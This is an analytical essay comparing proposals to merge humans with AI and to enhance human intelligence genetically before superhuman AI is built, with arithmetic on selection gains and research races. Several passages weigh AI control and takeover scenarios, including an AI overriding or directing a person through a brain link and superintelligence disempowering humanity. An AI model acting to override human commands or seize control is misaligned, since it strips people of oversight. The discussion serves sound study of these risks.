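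Altman argues that the merge has already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admits that he had a very hard time resisting the algorithms and was becoming extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. In this early form of the merge, the conflict between humans and machines had moved into the user's daily life.

Ordinary people also have conflicting desires, and mostly live with them. A dieter's appetite conflicts with her wish to lose weight, but both depend on the same body staying alive. If the AI part of a merged person depended on the human part in the same way, the one-team argument would be much stronger. But anyone with access to software can copy it, and an AI that could run elsewhere could keep running after the person died. On Altman's reasoning, the safest merge would therefore be one that neither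 side could leave, but it would also be the worst kind to enter by mistake because it would be permanent.

Merged people could still fight each other, as humans do now despite being one species. Vinge pointed out that millions of years of evolution have made people regard competition "in a deadly light". He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one grown from a human core.

### Tighter coupling

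Musk also hopes that a faster link would help people control AI. In Dubai he said that a high-bandwidth interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", according to ITPro. Bandwidth here means the information rate. His reasoning appears to be:

1. People can direct an AI only if their wishes reach it in time and in enough detail.
2. Speech and typing are too slow for this once AI thinks much faster than people.
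3. A brain interface could carry their wishes much faster.
4. So a brain interface would keep AI tied to human will.

Even an implant as fast as Musk wants would carry only data. An airline passenger with a headset can talk to the pilots, but a better headset would not let her fly the plane. She could direct the pilots only if they had to obey her and somebody could enforce this. Similarly, a person directs an AI through an implant only if the AI treats her signals as commands and cannot override them. An AI could use the same fast two-way link equally well to direct the person.

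Authority does need information, though. A minister who learns of every decision a week after it takes effect has little power in practice, even if the constitution grants it. Buterin (2023) defends the merge on these grounds in *My techno-optimism*, arguing that if people give feedback at each step of a decision, they have less incentive to leave high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is less likely to act completely at odds with human values. A faster link can therefore help people use authority they already have, though it cannot give them that authority.

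The gain from merging may be modest. Buterin expects brain interfaces to shorten the communication loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. If a supervisor spends three seconds on communication and two on judgement for each decision, a perfect link would remove the three seconds and let her make two and a half times as many decisions. But for an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, the speed Buterin imagines, waiting two seconds for her judgement would be like a person waiting 33 minutes. To shorten the wait further, the AI would have to do some of the judging itself, so the decisions would be partly the AI's.

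### Wide access

Musk told Axios that Neuralink's long-term aim was a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on it. His argument concerns power between people:

1. Whoever alone controls superhuman intelligence can dominate everyone else.
2. If AI stays separate from people, a few governments and corporations will control it.
3. Brain implants would spread superhuman intelligence among many people.
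4. So implants would prevent a few from dominating the rest.

But spreading intelligence may not require implants. Ball expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company at their command, and later a thousand-person one. People could use all of these through a screen. An implant also provides only a connection, so if the intelligence runs on a company's servers, customers with implants may depend on the monopolist as much as customers with phones do.

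Ian Pearson, a futurologist who supports merging, told Verdict that "at least some humans" need direct access to the same intelligence as the smartest AI. He considers this the only safe way to build AI smarter than people. The benefit of an implant, in his version, is that people who understood such an AI from the inside might be able to check it. But this would require only a small group, which might itself become the monopoly that Musk fears. One of Vinge's early readers similarly said that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite".

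Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The same should apply to augmented people. Suppose one person starts with an intelligence of 1 and another with 1.1, and both follow the growth equation from the previous section, again with c at 0.05. With p = 1, the leader stays 10% ahead forever. With p = 2, she is 57% ahead after 15 years and 11 times as intelligent after 18. Musk's argument therefore holds only if growth is fairly slow or an implant reaches nearly everyone at nearly the same time.

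Buterin doubts that a balance of power would maintain itself. The people who run Ethereum try to ensure that no single program controls more than half of its network. *My techno-optimism* reports that the leading program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it.

### The easier road

Vinge's reason for expecting that improving human minds, which he called intelligence amplification, would be easier than building pure AI runs as follows:

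1. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a mind, in humans.
2. Adding to a mind that works is easier than first working out what it is and then building another.
3. So amplifying people is easier than building superhuman AI from nothing.

He thought amplification was already happening, though the engineers responsible mostly didn't recognize it. Among other projects, he suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing decision software that both gives its user guidance and takes it. He cited as a precedent a speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals.

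A working system can still be hard to extend if nobody understands how it works. Vinge thought a brain link of 100 bits per second would be useful to stroke patients, and that it might not need precisely placed electrodes because the brain could learn to use it. A connection to the optic nerve might carry around a million bits per second, but it would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing pathways would be far harder still. He wondered whether the electrodes would have to be in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. By his own account, then, amplifying intelligence is easy with a keyboard but becomes very difficult at about the point where it would turn into a merge.

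The people who built today's AI also avoided the difficulty that Vinge expected to hold them back. They trained neural networks on huge amounts of material that people had produced, without first working out what human minds are. When Rob Wiblin, interviewing Buterin for 80,000 Hours, compared a human-AI hybrid to an aeroplane built around a bird, Buterin answered that AI developers already do something similar by training their systems on terabytes of text and video "created by birds". If he is right, AI developers have borrowed evolution's solutions without operating on anyone, and Vinge's first premise no longer favours amplification.

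Amplification may also take off more slowly than pure AI. *Re: Singularity*, a 1998 message to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, called enhancement a "Slow Horizon" with a relatively long takeoff time. A slower takeoff would give institutions more time to respond, but it is a disadvantage if others are building pure AI in the meantime.

Vinge saw amplification as the easier route and had hoped that thinking about it would turn up some clearly safer approaches, but he admitted that it hadn't. He felt sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

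### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Kurzweil has the most detailed timetable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that brains and AI would merge around 2045, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. He keeps both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), according to JD Supra's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024).

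Kurzweil expects the connection itself to come in the 2030s. In a talk reported in COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil*, he said that people would connect the top layer of the neocortex to the cloud. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain, which handles language and reasoning. He expects microscopic robots called nanobots to work inside the brain. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he points out that computing power that once filled a building now fits in a phone, and predicts that it will soon fit in a blood cell.

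After that, the part of a person's mind in the cloud can grow as computers improve, while the part in her skull stays much as it was. Kurzweil has said at different times that this will multiply human intelligence a millionfold or a billionfold by 2045. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, so if the connection first worked in 2035, intelligence would have to double every six months for ten years. A billionfold increase would require a doubling every four months.

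These numbers bear on who would be in charge. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, Kurzweil says that the non-biological portion of our intelligence "will predominate", and that this is basically what he means by the Singularity. If our total intelligence grew a millionfold and the biological part didn't grow, the biological part would be one millionth of the total. In answer to fears of a takeover, Kurzweil told TWiT that "it won't be us versus AI". That may be true, but such a small share would not by itself give the biological part control. A person's old wishes might still guide the larger mind, but someone would have to make sure they did, and Kurzweil's timetable does not include that step.

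The golden age Kurzweil expects goes well beyond an end to poverty and disease. Smith writes in *The Singularity is Nearer*, a review of the 2024 book, that Kurzweil envisions healthy people under eighty having the potential to live forever. Miles writes in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* that Kurzweil also thinks connected people will be funnier, sexier and better at expressing love. Yet Kurzweil says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil* that it is very hard to imagine what life will be like by 2045. If so, he needs some other basis for his confidence that people will enjoy it.

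His reputation as a forecaster lends a little support. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86%, though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower. On AI he has sometimes been too cautious. He expected a machine to pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029, but Buterin thinks it reasonable to say that AI did so in 2022 or 2023. But success in forecasting software is weak evidence about nanobots in the brain, which would have to pass medical trials as well as work.

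### Buterin's human superintelligence

Buterin argues for merging by rejecting the alternatives. One is for a single global body to build superintelligence and keep it under control. He doubts that people would trust any such body. *My techno-optimism* cites nine small polls he ran on Twitter, and in each one most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolize it with a ten-year lead. Another option is for many AIs to keep one another in check. He argues that once they are more powerful than people, nothing can restore the balance if one becomes stronger than the rest, and that even a stable balance would leave humans as pets. A third option, preventing superintelligence altogether, would take a world government able to find every small group with suitable computers. He told 80,000 Hours that if superintelligence is going to run the world, it should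 be human superintelligence.

Buterin's path begins with ordinary software. Most image generators produce a whole picture from one instruction, but he prefers tools in which the artist and the AI take turns revising it. He also likes the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI's planning, acting and interpretation of the world into separate components and insert human feedback between them. Brain interfaces come next, then biological improvements to the brain, and perhaps eventually uploading minds to computers. Because brain interfaces would read and write people's minds, he wants an open-source movement focused on security to take a leading role. His plan has a considerable advantage over Kurzweil's because the early steps would be worth taking even if the later ones proved impossible.

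Wiblin thought this vision was a false hope. He thought dangerous AI might arrive before good brain interfaces, and that a human component would slow the machine down, as a bird would slow down an aeroplane. The competition that had pushed people to use AI would then push them to drop the human. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas much of intelligence consists of dealing with other people, which evolution has prepared humans to do well. But he acknowledged that competition might eliminate the human contribution in the long run.

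This concession is awkward for Buterin, who recommends merging partly because he thinks a ban on pure AI would require an intolerable world government. As Wiblin observed, the hybrid might survive only with such a ban, in which case merging would not be an alternative to it.

A temporary restraint might be easier to accept. Buterin told Wiblin that any delay to AI only provides more time, and that people should decide how to use it. He would use it partly for d/acc, a programme for speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, possibly on a path to merging. The Chinese version of his follow-up essay, *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), repeats the warning that badly built superintelligence could disempower humanity irreversibly, and mentions progress on open-source imaging tools for brain interfaces. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article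 titled "d/acc* (2025), the essay also proposes legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a "soft pause" on hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. Such a pause could give brain interfaces time to catch up, but when it ended, merged humans would face the same competition from pure AI.

### Safety measure, consolation or goal

Advocates of merging differ in whether they would still want it if someone proved that AI would never harm anyone. Altman's argument in *The Merge* would then lose most of its force, because he recommends merging mainly as a safety measure, to avoid a conflict. An easier safety measure could replace it.

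Musk would still want merging if AI were harmless, since he expects even a harmless AI to leave people behind. Merging would then be closer to a consolation, because machines would lead but people could at least come along. He sometimes claims more, such as that the link might solve the control problem, but that claim needs the additional argument about authority.

Buterin would want to merge even if AI kept humans safe, because they would still be its pets. Wiblin told him that being looked after by vastly superior beings didn't sound so horrible, since he had enjoyed his childhood. Buterin answered that many people who could afford to retire in luxury keep working, and that some would rather live harshly as lions than peacefully as sheep. They disagreed about what makes a life good, which better engineering would not settle. Buterin accepted that people differ on this, so his argument may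 best support offering the merge to those who want it.

Ball thinks augmentation is probably the only way for people to keep up with the information and complexity that AI will bring, but he says nobody knows whether it will work. He has a much milder merge in mind than Kurzweil. He expects that devices worn outside the skull may be enough, and suggests people might need only a better user interface. His model is writing, which changed how people think without surgery. He notes that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it but can't write it down, and that a closer link might let AI draw on it. He wants individuals to choose for themselves, and is deeply sceptical of early regulation.

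Kurzweil sees merging with AI as a goal in itself. Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) describes his idea of it as the next stage of evolution, which suggests he would want it even if AI posed no danger. McConaghy is more explicit in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a set of slides promoting faster work on brain interfaces. He asks what people ultimately want, considers "not die" and exploring the cosmos, and settles on reshaping the cosmos.

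These differences matter most when a government considers slowing AI down. Someone who wants the merge for safety should welcome a delay if work on brain interfaces can continue, because implants need to arrive before superhuman AI to be sure of preventing a conflict with it. Someone who wants the merge as a consolation can wait some years for it. Kurzweil has the most to lose from a general slowdown, because he is counting on rapid progress in computing to produce the nanobots while he is alive to use them.

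## The case for making people smarter before building superhuman AI

The plan to make people smarter first, mostly by biological means, needs AI research to stop for a while, whereas Kurzweil's plan needs computing to keep advancing quickly. The smarter people would not merge with AI. They would either solve the alignment problem and build a safe superintelligence, or conclude that nobody should build one. They would have to be right about what to build, but they would not have to keep pace with the AI afterwards, as merged people would.

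### Yudkowsky's proposal

The best-known supporter of this plan is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sorted believers in the Singularity into three schools. In 2023 he called for a halt to training more powerful AI, and said a saner planet would shut it all down and work on human intelligence instead. He would have exempted AI that dealt only with biology and had not learned from the internet. He didn't expect governments to do any of this, and he described enhancement as a desperate last attempt.

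*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains what they want from augmentation. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near a solution and, worse, cannot tell whether they are near one. They compare this to alchemy. Nuclear physicists can turn lead into gold, and knowing how to do so ought to feel different from merely believing that one knows, but generations of alchemists could not tell the difference. People usually survive mistakes of this kind, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone.

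Some people do better than the alchemists. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were rationalizing, and would expect an idea to work only when it was going to work.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. They argue that augmented humans would be "pre-aligned" because their brains and emotions would be much the same as everyone else's. They admit that such a group might still grab power, but think the danger is manageable if the members are visibly kind to begin with, their intelligence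 rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

The supplement stresses that the plan cannot run alongside AI development, because augmented researchers would need years or decades and would lose a race against companies that did not care about alignment. The shutdown therefore has to come first, and Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who dislike human enhancement to support the shutdown anyway. They call augmentation only the most promising of several things to try afterwards, and are very uncertain that it would work. The plan is politically demanding, because it relies on the kind of long, general halt that Vinge thought competition would make impossible.

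### Why more intelligence might lower the risk

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, has worked out the position in the most detail. He spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, before turning to human intelligence amplification (HIA). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he asks whether HIA would raise or lower the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. He had always taken the answer for granted, and one reason he gives is that Yudkowsky says so, but his other reasons are better.

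He argues that good outcomes take more precision than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Piling up nuclear material that melts down is easier than building a reactor. Similarly, he thinks that building an AI that wreaks havoc takes fewer ideas than building one that does lasting good, so extra brainpower should help people build the beneficial AI more than the destructive one.

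Greater intelligence makes a larger difference when a problem allows only one try. Suppose the builders of a dangerous machine have a 10% chance of success at each attempt and can make thirty attempts. Their chance of succeeding at least once is about 96%. If greater intelligence doubles their chance per attempt, the total rises only to 99.9%. But someone who gets a single attempt to make the machine safe goes from a 10% chance to 20%, and so does everyone whose life depends on it. This seems to be the strongest part of the case. However, the same doubling also cuts the builders' expected wait from ten attempts to five, so the argument works best if the shutdown has already stopped them.

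Benson-Tilsen also expects abundance to weaken the motive for building AGI. Companies promise that AGI will cure diseases and produce cheap energy. If millions of human geniuses were already doing this, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI, and the gamble would be harder to justify publicly. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. He suspects that some clever children end up building AI because school stifled them or other children bullied them, though his guess at how many ranges from 4% to 40%.

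A commenter on his later post *New cause area* (2026) doubted this account of motives, arguing that people are building AGI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper than any genius and to arrive sooner, not because they fear a shortage of clever humans. Another commenter thought society would probably keep pursuing AGI even if augmentation showed that nobody needed it. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was quite uncertain about this and wanted somebody to study when AI researchers might give up the work. His point about public excuses holds up better, since a company would have a harder time defending its risks by promising a cure for cancer if people were already finding one.

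He also hopes that smarter developers would see the danger. Most people would recoil from a needle that had just been in the arm of someone with HIV, even though the virus is invisible, because they understand infection well enough for the threat to feel real. A sufficiently intelligent AI researcher might feel the same about an unaligned superintelligence. If many obviously more able people said that nobody should build it, today's researchers would find it harder to dismiss them as ignorant. He grants that very smart people can deceive themselves, but thinks self-deception gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete.

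Understanding the danger may not be enough to make developers stop. OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who signed the September 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion. A developer who fully understands the risk may still carry on because he expects a rival to do so if he stops. Smarter people might be better at negotiating an agreement that lets everyone stop, but a better understanding of the risk does not guarantee that diplomatic skill.

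Critics say that many of the new geniuses would go to work on AI, or that people lack wisdom more than cleverness. Benson-Tilsen replies that these are also hard problems that would take more brainpower to solve. That may be true in the long run, but he could make the same reply to almost any objection, and it doesn't show that the help would come before the harm.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen offers a "three-line proof", which he admits is not really a proof. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

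He takes the form of the argument from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). The two philosophers suspected that much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. In one study they cite, two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60% of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6% chose what the other group had.

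When someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present value is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few points in a wide range can be local optima, so she needs to explain why we happen to be at one. If she can't, it is reasonable to suspect bias.

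Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a trait as it is. Evolution has probably set the size of the human heart about right for the body. Making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious gain. To account for this kind of disruption, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, so people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that people should therefore also welcome the therapy where there was never any poison.

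Bostrom and Ord asked whether enhancement would be good overall. Benson-Tilsen asks only about existential risk from AI, and on that question their test is much easier for an opponent to pass. The opponent can sensibly give the answer Benson-Tilsen rules out, that less intelligence would be safer. If people had been a little less clever, they might not yet know how to build dangerous AI. Bostrom and Ord recognize that an opponent can pass the test this way. They say the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to giving parents more control over their children's traits, may pass because he seems to think parents have too much already. They also allow the test to apply to a particular group, so one can ask whether the world would be safer if the few thousand people working on the most advanced AI were all slightly worse at it. Many people who worry about AI would say yes, and they need not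 be biased.

Someone who says yes could still support a large increase in intelligence. Perhaps the most dangerous level is in the middle, where people are clever enough to build a superintelligence but not clever enough to align it. Lowering intelligence would then reduce the risk, raising it slightly might increase the risk, and raising it enough would reduce the risk again. This is a better argument for strong amplification than the three-line proof, but the reversal test does little to support it. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum. Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that their account of the test needs modifying even for its original purpose.

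### Seven standard deviations

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen aims for many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity is spread. On the usual IQ scale it is 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and seven standard deviations above the mean would be an IQ of 205. If intelligence follows a bell curve that far out, about one person in a trillion is born at that level, so probably nobody ever has been. No test could confirm such a score, because testers calibrate IQ by comparing people with one another.

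He chose the figure because he thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the few decades available. He does not go higher because every change to how human beings are produced carries risks. It is unclear how anyone could know that seven is enough and five is not.

The target also makes it harder to defend the claim that augmented people come pre-aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares make that claim about modest enhancement, which leaves people recognizably like the rest of us. The more someone differs from any human who has ever lived, the less we can infer about her behaviour from the good behaviour of past geniuses. Supporters want her to be similar enough to other people to share their values but capable enough to solve problems they cannot, and it is unclear whether any level of enhancement satisfies both.

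By Vinge's definition, she would also count as a greater-than-human intelligence, so the plan would itself cross his threshold. Supporters can at least say that it would do so slowly, because a brain has to fit in a skull and a child takes about twenty years to grow up.

### Algernon's law

An obvious objection to any easy way of making people smarter is that evolution should have produced it already. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, stated this as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation makes a mouse, and then a man, brilliant for a short time. If a simple mutation had made our ancestors smarter without any drawback, those who carried it would have had more children, and everyone would carry it now. So an enhancement must either have a drawback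 or be something that evolution could not produce.

Both conditions leave a good deal of room for making people smarter. Some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. A larger brain needs more food, which was a serious problem on the savanna but isn't in a rich country today, and Bostrom and Ord point out that caesarean sections have eased the limit the birth canal placed on head size. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, but people might happily accept a change that made them better mathematicians and slightly less fertile. Benson-Tilsen adds that engineers have materials evolution never had, such as metal wires, and can select for intelligence far more strongly than nature did.

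Evolution may also have missed a simple way to make people smarter. Finney (2002), in a reply to Yudkowsky, estimated that human intelligence had been evolving for about a million years, or 50,000 generations. Bacteria that divide every hour go through 50,000 generations in about six years.

The law is the strongest objection to simple treatments such as drugs. Benson-Tilsen has no hope for those anyway, and dismisses brain training, memory systems and existing "smart drugs" as "weaksauce". The law is a weaker objection to combining thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, because those variants already exist in healthy people and ordinary reproduction would practically never bring most of them together in one child.

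### Editing, wiring and copying brains

The overview begins with a table of estimates for the methods, but Benson-Tilsen stresses that he made up the numbers. His explanations of how each method would work deserve more attention.

Adult gene editing would introduce variants associated with higher IQ into the brain cells of living people. Its great advantage is that the patients can consent and are already trained. But the editing tools are hard to deliver throughout the brain, so many cells would not receive them, and the tools can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, when the brain is developing, and changing them later would have little effect. His optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

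He is doubtful about connecting a brain to a computer, the method that advocates of merging prefer, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help neurons think. He would rather connect brain tissue to brain tissue, since neurons already work with other neurons. One version would add fast artificial links between distant parts of a single brain. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. He guesses that a large effect would take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill neurons. Another version would link two people's brains and might need perhaps a hundredth as many connections. He gives no upper limit on the gains from either version, and it isn't clear that two people with linked brains would do much better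 philosophy than two people talking.

Surgeons might instead add brain tissue. They would grow over 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplant them, or keep the tissue in a vat and wire it to the patient's brain. In principle, tissue in a vat could expand indefinitely. Human brain tissue grown in a dish has connected itself to the brains of mice, which gives the idea some support. But scientists cannot yet grow high-quality neurons, the surgery would be risky, and a shortage of neurons may not be what limits human thought. He again gives no figure for the gain.

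Whole brain emulation has the highest potential, since a copied mind could run faster than a biological brain and on more hardware than a skull could hold. Benson-Tilsen also trusts it the least of the methods. Scientists have some understanding of what a neuron does within a second, but know little about the slower changes that thinking also depends on. Engineers would have to fill in the missing details by trial and error, and might end up with a mind whose values were no longer quite human. Even a partial success might teach AI companies how to build AGI. Emulation gives up much of what made augmentation attractive, which was that it started from a working human being.

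### The selection arithmetic

Benson-Tilsen puts his hopes in reprogenetics, writing, "This is the way that will work." The method relies on polygenic scores, which predict anyone's test results from their DNA. To make one, geneticists compare the DNA and test results of very many people, estimate the small effect of each genetic variant, and add up the effects. They don't need to understand how the brain produces intelligence.

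He cites a score that explains about 12% of the variance in IQ. Its correlation with IQ is the square root of that, 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. A child whose score is one standard deviation above average will therefore have, on average, an IQ a third of a standard deviation above average. If parents could have a child whose score was ten standard deviations above average, the expected gain would be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

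Choosing among embryos yields far less than ten standard deviations. Some parents who use IVF already choose by polygenic score, mostly to avoid disease. Siblings' scores spread only about 0.7 times as widely as strangers' do. The best of ten embryos will on average score 1.5 of these smaller standard deviations above the family's mean. That gives about five IQ points, again assuming that each full standard deviation of score adds a third of a standard deviation of IQ. With a hundred embryos, the gain is only about nine points. Parents would have to search through about 10^23 people to find a score ten standard deviations above the mean by luck alone.

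Laboratories would therefore have to raise the score in steps. They might edit many variants in a stem cell, or pick the best chromosomes from several cells and combine them. They might also repeat meiosis, the cell division that shuffles the parents' genes to make eggs and sperm, and keep the highest-scoring cells from each round. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this last method could provide ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000, if somebody first learns to induce meiosis in a dish.

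The main obstacle comes afterwards, because nobody yet knows how to reliably restore the chemical marks a cell's DNA needs for a baby to develop healthily. Eggs and sperm carry these marks, which control which genes are active in the embryo. A cell that has spent months in a laboratory will not have the right ones.

The arithmetic is correct, but it extends a relationship observed among ordinary people to scores that no person has ever had. Variants that each add a little on their own might add less in combination. Part of a score's success can also reflect upbringing, because parents who pass on certain genes also provide a certain kind of home. Changing a child's genes would not reproduce that part. Scores work less well, too, for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original data. The expected gain depends on how much of the variance the score really explains through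 genes:

| Variance explained | Correlation | Gain from ten standard deviations of selection | IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.24 | 2.4 | 37 |
| 12% | 0.35 | 3.5 | 52 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 5.0 | 75 |
| 49% | 0.70 | 7.0 | 105 |

So the present score would not produce the people Benson-Tilsen wants. It would have to explain about half of the variance for ten standard deviations of selection to raise the average child to seven standard deviations above the mean. He reckons that genes account for over 70% of differences in IQ, which gives him some grounds for expecting better scores. Children would still vary around their expected IQ. If the 50-point estimate held and the rest of the variation was normal, roughly one child in 20,000 would reach seven standard deviations, compared with one in a trillion today. A programme with a million children might then produce about fifty such people.

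In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen says that he is not a trained biologist and that his articles have not been peer-reviewed. He believes his main conclusions would survive expert criticism, and has offered to pay a geneticist or stem-cell biologist to examine them. Some experts have checked parts of the work, though not to his satisfaction. When one commenter worried that selecting for IQ would also bring mental illness, he replied that most psychiatric conditions are less common among people with high IQs, that autism is a slight exception, and that parents could select against its genes at the same time.

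Another commenter pointed out that removing lead from children's surroundings raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is a fantastic thing to do, but the same lead can only be removed once, and removing it does little to increase the number of people with the very highest IQs. Raising the average would help most if people mainly fail to carry out good ideas they already have, but alignment looks more like a problem for which nobody yet has the right idea.

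### Children as a means

Benson-Tilsen lists as a drawback that a child cannot consent to having her genes chosen, and suggests that her parents could partly compensate by also choosing genes for exceptional health and sanity. Several of his readers objected more broadly to what they saw as a revival of eugenics. One wrote that he would have no say in how governments used the technology once it existed.

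He answers that reprogenetics should be voluntary for parents, cheap enough for everyone, and developed first by a liberal democracy. He also wants a "motivational firewall". Although his own motive is to reduce the risk from AI, he does not want anyone to use that risk to pressure parents, so he argues that the technology must be good for families even if AI poses no danger. This position is honourable but might be hard to keep to in an emergency, because a government that believed human survival depended on a few thousand extraordinary children would be strongly tempted to make sure they were born.

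## The case that augmentation raises the risk

Benson-Tilsen also wrote the most thorough case against his own project. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), he collected every reason he could find to think that smarter people would make an AGI catastrophe more likely. He said he did not believe many of the arguments as stated, though some gave him real pause. Two months later, in *New cause area*, he still thought amplification would lower the risk, but said he wasn't sure.

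He has in mind gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, and assumes they would be available to everyone, because he thinks reserving them for good people would be wrong and probably impossible. This assumption makes his own side harder to defend, since supporters can't answer an objection by promising that only the right people would become smarter.

### A race in which both sides speed up

Extra brainpower might help capabilities research (work that makes AI more able) more than it helps alignment research. Someone with a new training method can test it on an existing model. If it works, other people can combine it with different designs and datasets, so one success leads to several more, and many teams can do this at the same time. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers have less to test, because most of the important problems will appear only in AI systems that nobody has built yet. They often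 make progress by learning that a whole class of solutions fails. He compares this to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, where mathematicians have proved that several natural strategies cannot work. A newcomer has to understand most of those failures before she can choose a promising direction, so adding a thousand newcomers does not make the work a thousand times faster.

If alignment research is on course to finish after capabilities research, speeding up both equally would not change the order. Suppose AI developers need 10 more years to build a superintelligence, and alignment researchers need 12 to learn how to make one safe. If augmentation doubles the speed of both groups, they need 5 and 6 years, so the superintelligence still arrives a year before anyone knows how to make it safe. If augmentation multiplies the speed of capabilities research by c and the speed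 of alignment research by a, alignment research finishes first only when 12/a is less than 10/c, which means a must be more than 1.2 times c.

| Speed-up of capabilities | Speed-up of alignment | Years to superintelligence | Years to alignment | Alignment arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 10 | 12 | 2 years late |
| 2 times | 2 times | 5 | 6 | 1 year late |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 5 | 8 | 3 years late |
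| 2 times | 2.5 times | 5 | 4.8 | about 2 months early |

The one advantage of doubling both speeds is that alignment arrives one year late instead of two. If governments could delay developers by one year but not two, augmentation would allow alignment to be ready in time. But governments would have only 5 years to arrange the delay, instead of 10.

The required advantage grows if augmentation starts late. If it begins to help only in year 8, capabilities research has 2 years left and alignment research has 4, so alignment's speedup factor must be twice that of capabilities, rather than 1.2 times.

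Higher intelligence may also speed up only part of alignment research. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment depends more than capabilities research does on patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, which are less closely related to IQ than technical skill is. If a higher IQ would not shorten half of the 12 years of work, doubling the speed of the other half reduces the total only to 9 years. Even if the other half took no time at all, the remaining 6 years would be too long if capabilities research takes 5.

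The example is too hopeful in one respect. People probably have to know how to build a superintelligence before they can build an aligned one, so the safe project includes much of the dangerous one. In that case, faster alignment research is not enough to ensure that the aligned machine is built first. Somebody who could already build the unsafe one also has to choose to wait.

Supporters can reply that augmentation would help alignment more than capabilities research, because it would increase the share of extremely clever people the most. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment mainly needs such people, while capabilities research can make good use of moderately clever ones. If IQ follows a bell curve, raising everyone's score by 15 points multiplies the share of people above 130 by about 7, but the share above 175 by about 110.

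Some capabilities research needs extremely clever people too. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which uses large, expensive training runs to scale up ideas that already work, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Red research needs huge data centres, so governments can find and regulate it, but people can do Blue research on ordinary computers. Blue research also depends heavily on difficult ideas, so brilliant newcomers would speed it up.

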